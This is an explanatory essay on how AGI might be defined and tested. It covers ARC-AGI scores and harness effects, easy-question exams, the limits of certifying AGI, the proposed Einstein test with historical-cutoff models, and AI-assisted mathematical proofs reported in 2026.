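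The ARC tests use unfamiliar tasks that need very little background knowledge and are easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original version. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each task, and the organizers kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. Some people can therefore solve each task, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

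Critics have questioned what the puzzles measure. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that earlier language models could solve similar problems when researchers described the grids in words, so the original test might have measured image recognition. AI systems can now solve most of ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual contest, whose entries must run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

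ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier static puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished, to compare how much experience people and machines needed.

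| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported by ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the launch figure. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both November figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

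The two columns differ in the harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. In July The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix, which was to keep the reasoning and summarize old material when the conversation gets too long. ARC Prize replied that its scores use no company's special settings, so that the comparison is fair. By September it was publishing both results. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

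The harness affected the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far more than reasoning effort did. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. Strands Agents, which develops harnesses, reports a similar gap for Anthropic's Opus 5, which it says scored 30.16% on the standard setup and 99.95% with the Strands harness.

The standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same interface. The adapted score seems more informative for judging whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game. Human players remember the reasoning behind their moves, and ARC Prize's adapted harness preserves memory without giving hints about the games. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard setup, and a system that fails when someone changes how it stores its notes is less adaptable than a person.

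### What a perfect score leaves open

With the adapted harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra beat people on ARC Prize's measure of efficiency. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

"As efficiently as a human" could also refer to money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The phrase could instead refer to all the experience a player has before the first move. Chollet's idea requires some allowance for that experience, but counting actions within the game leaves out the enormous amount of text and code that a model has processed in training. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by building games that need only elementary knowledge.

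If a definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, one skill that people pick up easily and a system can't is enough to show that the system falls short, but no finite set of games can test every skill. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It still holds that position, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world often lacks both. OpenAI, however, declared the AGI era in September on the strength of the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, disagreed. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

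ARC Prize describes each of its tests as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it is already planning tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. New tests could keep raising the standard for AGI indefinitely, but the approach has a natural end point, because the gap closes when nobody can devise a task that ordinary people learn easily and AI doesn't. An operational definition would also need a stopping rule, for example that several independent teams search for such a task for a year and find none.

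### Ceilings and floors

People were still finding such tasks in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, gave each question six times to each of 18 models and used the results to estimate two probabilities. The ceiling is the chance that a model gets at least one correct answer when it tries each of the four questions four times. The floor is the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

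| Model | Single attempt | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Small error rates add up quickly over 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a success rate of 97.8% would give a floor of about 70% (0.978^16). Its actual floor is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from questions they sometimes got right.

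Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning barely helped. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its floor rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original question and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Individual accuracy on those questions was 90.8%, lower than the best models' accuracy on a single attempt. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer the variants or repeat the questions, so the human floor is unknown. People had the most trouble with mathematics and logic, while models had the most trouble with counting objects and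 reading text in pictures.

A definition that averages over tasks would therefore rank the best models above a typical person on this exam, but ARC Prize's definition would not, because the models still lack a few easy skills. The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, since the researchers chose questions that models had gotten wrong. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected, so the remaining failures aren't just the mistakes used to select the questions.

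### Whether anyone can certify AGI

Each of these tests uses a particular mixture of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that the claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning unless the mixture is specified. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of time, memory and other resources. The system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, learning from limited practice, robustness, and accurately estimating how likely it is to succeed.

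The breadth condition is the simplest. If someone draws a task τ at random from μ, the system must reach a performance threshold θ with high enough probability:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The number δ is the failure rate allowed by the definition. Any system that does well on some tasks and badly on others can meet this condition under one mixture of tasks and fail it under another. This is also true of people, because their abilities suit the tasks they usually face.

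Majumdar then shows that a change in the mixture can make a system lose its AGI status. If δ is 5%, the system needs a success rate of at least 95%. A system that passes every task in the current mixture would drop to 94% if 6% of the mixture were replaced with a task it can't do. Majumdar describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires the shift to be larger than δ. A tiny shift is enough only for a system that is already close to the limit. For example, a system that fails 4.9% of the time would lose its status after a shift of about 0.11%.

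He claims that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The claim rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties that depend on what a program does and not on how its code is written. A program could first run an arbitrary calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, behave exactly as an AGI would. That program is AGI only if the calculation finishes, so a procedure that always identified AGI correctly could also be used to determine whether any calculation will finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

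The argument needs several assumptions:

- The tasks, their frequencies, the thresholds and the budget are fixed in advance.
- Systems and tasks have finite descriptions, and a computer can simulate how they interact.
- At least one possible system meets the definition and at least one does not.
- The certifier must always reach a verdict, and it must never be wrong about any system that anyone could describe.

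The last assumption is far stricter than a regulator would need. A regulator has to assess particular systems, and can answer "not proven" when the evidence is unclear. The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem doesn't clearly apply to the systems that Majumdar's definition covers. The theorem concerns programs that can run forever, but the definition gives every system a fixed budget, which the program in the example would exceed if its calculation ran too long. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit on each, an evaluator could in principle run the system on all of them and compute the answer.

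Ordinary statistical testing is still possible. Suppose an evaluator draws 59 tasks at random from a stated mixture and the system passes all of them. If its true success rate were below 95%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate on that mixture is at least 95%. The tasks must be new to the system, and the evaluator would have to draw a new sample if the mixture changed. Even then, 59 tasks could easily miss a rare but disastrous failure.

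Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on an AI certifying that its modified successor is AGI. Human developers have never had such a guarantee. They release a new model when limited tests suggest it is better than the old one, and an AI that built its own successor could do the same, with the same risk of missing a serious fault.

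## The difference between answering a question and proposing a hypothesis

Nearly every test described so far gives the system a task somebody else has chosen. Scientists also propose explanations nobody asked them to check and decide which problems deserve years of work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks a system that can't do this isn't AGI, however many problems it solves. Building a successor would also involve deciding what to try.

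### A ladder of tasks

Scientific tasks can be arranged by how much of the work somebody else has already done:

1. Recalling a known answer. The closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Anyone can look this up.
2. Solving a new problem that someone else has stated. Biologists spent decades trying to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded.
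3. Proposing a testable explanation. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit.
4. Choosing which question to ask. Physicists had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Einstein decided that this needed explaining, and it led him to general relativity, his theory of gravity.

Proving a famous conjecture can take far more skill than thinking of a dull new question, but someone solving a stated problem has help that someone proposing a question or hypothesis lacks. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that protein folding had a clear objective, which was to find the shape with the least energy, and about 150,000 known structures to learn from.

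AI systems are now very good at answering set questions. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere regraded six widely used physics tests. They found only 12 genuine physics errors in 250 answers that the tests had marked wrong. The leading models' scores had been as low as 30%, and rose as high as 94% once the researchers fixed the flawed questions.

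Some results fall between answering a question and proposing a hypothesis. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything* describes how the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook. Their program recovered all 100 from the data, but people had already chosen the quantities to measure and knew that an equation connected them, whereas Kepler had to work out for himself what to look for in years of planetary observations.

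### Three senses of "new"

An idea can be new to the model, meaning that it was not in the training data, just as an ancient theorem is new to a student who works it out without having seen it. An idea can also be new to the field. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo found strategies that people had missed in more than 2,000 years of playing Go. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he had been waiting for AI to produce something novel, but that there were higher levels of creativity.

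The hardest kind of novelty requires new concepts, as the history of special relativity shows. Physicists in the 1880s believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's motion through the ether to cause a tiny difference in travel time, but didn't find it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten just enough to cancel the expected difference. Einstein's 1905 explanation dropped the ether and changed what physicists meant by space and time.

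Lorentz's proposal was new to the field, but it kept the old picture of space and time. The finished form of his theory used the same equations as Einstein's and predicted the same measurements. Someone who judged the two theories only by their predictions would miss Einstein's conceptual advance.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) suggests judging a discovery by imagining that one could read everything people wrote before it and everything they wrote after it. The discovery qualifies if its concepts were not present "in an appreciable form" beforehand and later changed human affairs. The paper excludes lucky finds such as penicillin, and also the periodic table, which it attributes to exhaustive search.

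The word "appreciable" is open to interpretation. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes Maxwell's 19th-century theory of electromagnetism as already containing the seed of special relativity. If a precursor like this counts against an idea's novelty, few ideas are wholly new.

### Testable and worth testing

Le Verrier's hypothesis that an unseen planet caused the drift in Mercury's orbit was wrong, but it was a good hypothesis because it could be tested. Astronomers knew roughly where to look, searched for decades and found nothing. If he had proposed an undetectable planet whose only effect was the drift already observed, no observation could have counted against it.

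A hypothesis needs to be worth testing as well as testable, because experiments cost money and a language model can produce hypotheses almost for free. Suppose a model lists 1,000 testable hypotheses about a disease, of which ten are true, and a laboratory can afford 20 experiments. If the laboratory picks at random, it will confirm an average of 0.2 hypotheses. If the model ranks the list so that five of the top 20 are true, the laboratory can test those 20 and confirm five, which is 25 times as many. AI researchers call this kind of judgment research taste.

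It is hard to write down how scientists rank ideas. The physicist Max Planck had a formula for the radiation of hot objects that fit experiments well but not perfectly. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, recalls that Planck refused to dismiss the mismatch as error, and his persistence led to the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. The writer Ian Leslie points to deep convictions, such as Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun. These convictions drew scientists toward explanations that the data alone didn't suggest. Similar convictions have surely led many forgotten scientists nowhere, so a conviction only suggests where to search.

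### Hassabis's requirement

In a January 2026 interview at Davos, which appears in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. It must be able to come up with "a breakthrough conjecture", not just solve one. His standard example is general relativity, and the equivalent in art is a new genre of the kind that Picasso or Mozart created. He said that solving any number of Erdős problems, mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős, would not show this ability.

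He has also asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented the game. AlphaGo had the rules and could tell whether it had won, while an inventor has to create the rules without a similar way to check the result. Inventing Go is a vivid example but a poor operational test, because people may need years of play to find out whether a new game is any good.

Kantrowitz objected that a system with all these abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have come up with new theories: "It’s rare, but it’s possible with the human brain architecture." He therefore compares AI with the best a human brain can do, which is a much higher standard than "Competent" AGI on his colleagues' scale.

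At Davos, Demis Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. Later in 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

One of his own researchers doubts that today's kind of model can get there. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans:

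- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans came from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Abduction produces a possible explanation, which still needs checking. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

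Einstein may well have needed abduction, but it doesn't follow that a model trained on text can't learn it. Models often make abductive guesses, for example when they infer from an error message which line of a program caused it. It's doubtful whether they can produce an explanation that needs a concept missing from their training text, but an experiment could test that.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed such an experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive something like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI".

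Benrimoh and colleagues had published a test with the same name a year earlier. They meant it as a test for potential superintelligence, and their example was special relativity, with a cutoff in 1905. Their procedure is much more detailed, and it can be adapted to the 1911 version:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. A committee checks that nothing in the method favors a particular answer, and only then reveals which discovery it has chosen.
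2. The committee collects the knowledge available up to the cutoff and removes anything later. The developers train the system on this collection.
3. The committee gives the system problems that puzzled scientists at the time. In 1911, one was that Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light.
4. The system can request experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people could have done the experiments at the time, and can refuse any that would have cost far more than the original discovery required.
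5. The system stops when it has an answer or decides that it can't find one. The judges then compare any answer with the historical theory.

The answer doesn't have to look like Einstein's, but it must be formally equivalent to his theory or include it. For general relativity, that means equations equivalent to

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes the curvature of space and time. The right side describes the matter and energy present, multiplied by constants that include Newton's gravitational constant G and the speed of light c.

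Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that judges could also score how closely a system predicts a physical quantity. Mercury's orbit would be a weak test, because the figure of 43 arcseconds was already published and a system could adjust a bad theory to fit it. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better test, since astronomers did not measure it until 1919. General relativity predicts about 1.7 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half that, so a system that answered 0.8 would only have matched his earlier result.

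Text from before the 1911 cutoff includes special relativity and Einstein's 1907 argument that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Einstein had already chosen the question and found part of the answer, so a test with this cutoff mainly measures whether a system can propose an explanation. Testing whether it can choose the question would require an earlier cutoff and a much vaguer prompt.

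### Attempts with models from the past

The best-known attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. 张 reports that it used text from before 1900 and aimed at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla described physical observations to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in separate packets of energy. The model came close once, answering that light breaks up into many independent pulses. But it failed most of the time, and it usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the ideas.

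Hla's published descriptions of his models show how hard it is to keep later knowledge out. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a strict version, whose training ends with reinforcement learning on discovery, and notes that the standard version was trained on some data from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for his physics reasoning models, had extra training on physics texts up to 1905. By then Planck had published his work on discrete energy, and J. J. Thomson had suggested in lectures that light might be concentrated in specks. If the answer about pulses came from a model trained on such texts, it is much less impressive.

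Other teams have measured leakage directly. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, which Nick Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how badly it predicted the wording. Its predictions were worse for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that most later knowledge was absent. But 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, and that some of the historical documents were misdated. An average over thousands of events can't rule out a few later pages in the training text, and one page about relativity could invalidate an Einstein test.

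Knowledge can also leak when developers teach the model to hold a conversation, because someone has to write the examples. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) limited the vocabulary of those examples to words found in historical documents. They also built a set of 2,344 events to test the model's knowledge and check for information from after its cutoff.

Prompts can reveal even more of the answer than the training text. Hla gave his model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, so a correct answer would have shown only that the model could develop Einstein's idea. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against hints, yet in one of their own sample questions they ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks.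 Nobody had observed time dilation by 1905, and it follows from the theory the system is supposed to discover.

Even with perfect filtering and a fair prompt, there may be too little old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model that cost about $1,440 to train on books from 1880 to 1914. It imitated the style of the period well, but its passages were less coherent than those of a modern model. Hla trained a second model, *GPT-1905*, on English books and newspapers, so its training data leaves out most of the original German papers Einstein relied on.

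| Model | Training text | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 22 billion | 3.29 billion |
| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | About 40 billion | 3.29 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 1880 to 1914 | 26.5 billion | 0.77 billion |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | Before 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 280 times as much as the largest collection in the table. If a historical model failed, it could be because language models can't make conceptual leaps, or because this one never learned to reason. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model of the same size on the same amount of modern text and giving it ordinary physics problems. If it failed those too, they could learn little about creativity from the historical model's failure.

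### One target and very few human passes

If the only target is a discovery as famous as general relativity, developers who know it is coming can adjust their methods until something works, and one success among thousands of attempts might be luck. Having the committee choose the discovery in secret makes such tuning harder, and using several discoveries makes luck a less likely explanation. Benrimoh and colleagues think that reproducing even one discovery would be remarkable and that five or ten would be extraordinary. They also recommend limits on time and computing power.

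Almost no human would pass this test. Thousands of educated people had access to the physics of 1911, but it was Einstein who found general relativity, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, while David Hilbert came close to the final equations. Hassabis replies that human brains have done it, which explains why he wants AGI to have this ability. But the test still isn't a fair measure of the ordinary human level, and a system that failed it could still do most people's jobs.

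Passing the test wouldn't be enough to show that a system is AGI either, despite what Hassabis said in New Delhi, because his own definition requires all human cognitive abilities. The test makes most sense as a check for one ability he thinks current systems lack.

### Whether the right equations are enough

An online essay, also called *The Einstein Test*, objects that the test evaluates only the result. Einstein spent a decade on the problem, tried approaches that failed, and had to learn new mathematics from Grossmann. A system might produce the same equations by fitting a mathematical structure to known anomalies, or even by retrieving them from a lookup table, and the judges would see no difference.

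The lookup table is the weaker part of this objection. To write a table that turns the physics of 1911 into general relativity, somebody would already have to know general relativity, and a properly run test excludes that kind of leakage. It is also unclear why an AGI should have to repeat Einstein's mistakes. People credit him with the discovery even though, as the essay concedes, he couldn't fully reconstruct how he made it.

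The worry about fitting is more serious, but further questions can address it. A system that has found a general law should be able to apply it to cases unlike those it has seen. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues on the difference between predicting well and understanding. As 张 recounts, they trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about the orbits, but when they looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different and incorrect law for each planetary system. Judges of an Einstein test could look for the same inconsistency by asking about black holes or the expansion of the universe.

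Other researchers avoid historical text. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary, to separate rediscovery from recall. This takes less compute than training a new model, but a modern model may still recognize a famous idea without its usual terms. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* uses invented worlds and scores four steps separately: finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, making predictions and reviewing the theory. Nobody has published the laws of these worlds, so a model can't simply recall them, though the designer has still decided that there is a law to find.

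*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) explains how it could be useful to learn that AI systems can find simple theories in artificial worlds or rediscover historical ones, even if they made no comparable progress in real physics. The obstacle might then be that the remaining laws of nature are too complex or too hard to test.

After their historical test, Benrimoh and colleagues would train the successful systems on everything known today and test them on open problems. The answers couldn't leak because nobody would know them yet, so the judges would have to check a proof or wait for an experiment, as astronomers did for general relativity in 1919.

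## Whether AI systems now produce new hypotheses

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorized almost every known fact but had not, as far as he knew, made a single new discovery. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes him to show how recently people could say this. By December 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. But most of the new results answer questions that people had already asked. To judge where a result falls between recalling facts and choosing questions, one needs to know who chose the question, who had the main idea and who checked the result.

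### Two counterexamples

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. More precisely, for any ε > 0, however small, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. The disproof means that, for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. METR notes that a month before the announcement, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had included the question in his list of the ten most important.

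The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of n numbers into another. A determinant built from the formulas' derivatives measures how much they stretch or shrink a tiny region around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials reverses the formulas. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model to the public a few weeks earlier, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the answer.

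Finding such a counterexample is much harder than checking it, which only requires computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed, so the model probably narrowed its search to promising candidates.

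### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a February test of an internal model on ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. By August, OpenAI was announcing solutions to open problems in batches. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help.

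On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had given a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For those results, a person is unlikely to have supplied the key idea partway through.

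But people can contribute in other ways. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions. The company chose these 4,000 problems, and somebody had to separate the successes from the failures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean, counted such proofs for about 45% of the papers. The rest depend on ordinary checking, which can miss mistakes. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

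### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that a certain function, called zeta, equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that for every x of at least 2,657

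|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

At a trillion, for example, the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million, out of roughly 37.6 billion primes.

In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised a bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct of the request. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that the work seemed to contain a real new idea (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*).

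By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Alpöge announced the full proof on November 20. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the search toward the right version of the full problem before Claude "far outpaced" him.

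His main example concerns Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. The method uses functions that have several zeros at the same point. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros with derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives in the ordinary sense. Claude and Alpöge replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed using √X steps in the chain for a sum that covers the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

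This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. He says he chose the direction, so a human still played an important part. His timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so another company's model may also have contributed to the work.

There is much less doubt about whether the proof is correct. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it. Because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, reviewers also used separately written tools to confirm that the conclusion matched the community's vetted statement of the hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that an independent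 rebuild reproduced the exported proof exactly.

### An algorithm that its authors credit to a model

Three days later, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found an algorithm whose expected running time is proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. The new algorithm is as fast without them, which settles a question that had been open for decades.

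Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Researchers usually have an incentive to claim the main ideas for themselves, so this statement is fairly strong evidence that the model produced them.

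| Result in 2026 | Who chose the question | Who had the main idea | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Erdős, in 1946 | OpenAI's model | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | Claude, working with Alpöge | Independent mathematicians |
| Zeta bound (August) | Claude, after a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, building on human work | Two Anthropic mathematicians, and Lean |
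| 722 manuscripts (October) | OpenAI chose the list | OpenAI's model, mostly from one prompt | Lean, for about 45% of the papers |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge and Claude | Several proof-checking programs |
| Minimum spanning trees (November) | A long-open human problem | GPT-6.2 Astra | The paper's three authors |

### New ideas inside old questions

Some of these results involved more than solving a stated problem, because a long proof also requires guesses along the way. Nobody told Claude that a chain of √X theta lifts might work. It had to suggest this before anyone could check it, much as a scientist suggests a cause before testing it. This is a smaller step than finding Einstein's assumptions, but it makes Zahavy's claim that language models can't make such leaps harder to defend as a general rule.

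In June, Tao was still predicting a future of "big mathematics", in which humans do the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work (Willison, 2026). In the Riemann proof, however, by Alpöge's account, the model supplied some of the most creative steps, and in the spanning tree paper it supplied nearly all of them.

It is harder to judge whether any of these results contains a new concept, as Einstein's account of space and time did. Lean can guarantee that every step of a proof is valid, but it can't measure how original the steps are. In March Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's that draws on an enormous amount of number theory, which sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics.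 Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

### Biology and the dispute over an enzyme

Testing a hypothesis about nature requires an experiment, which takes longer than running a proof checker. Biology has fewer clear cases, and people argue more about them.

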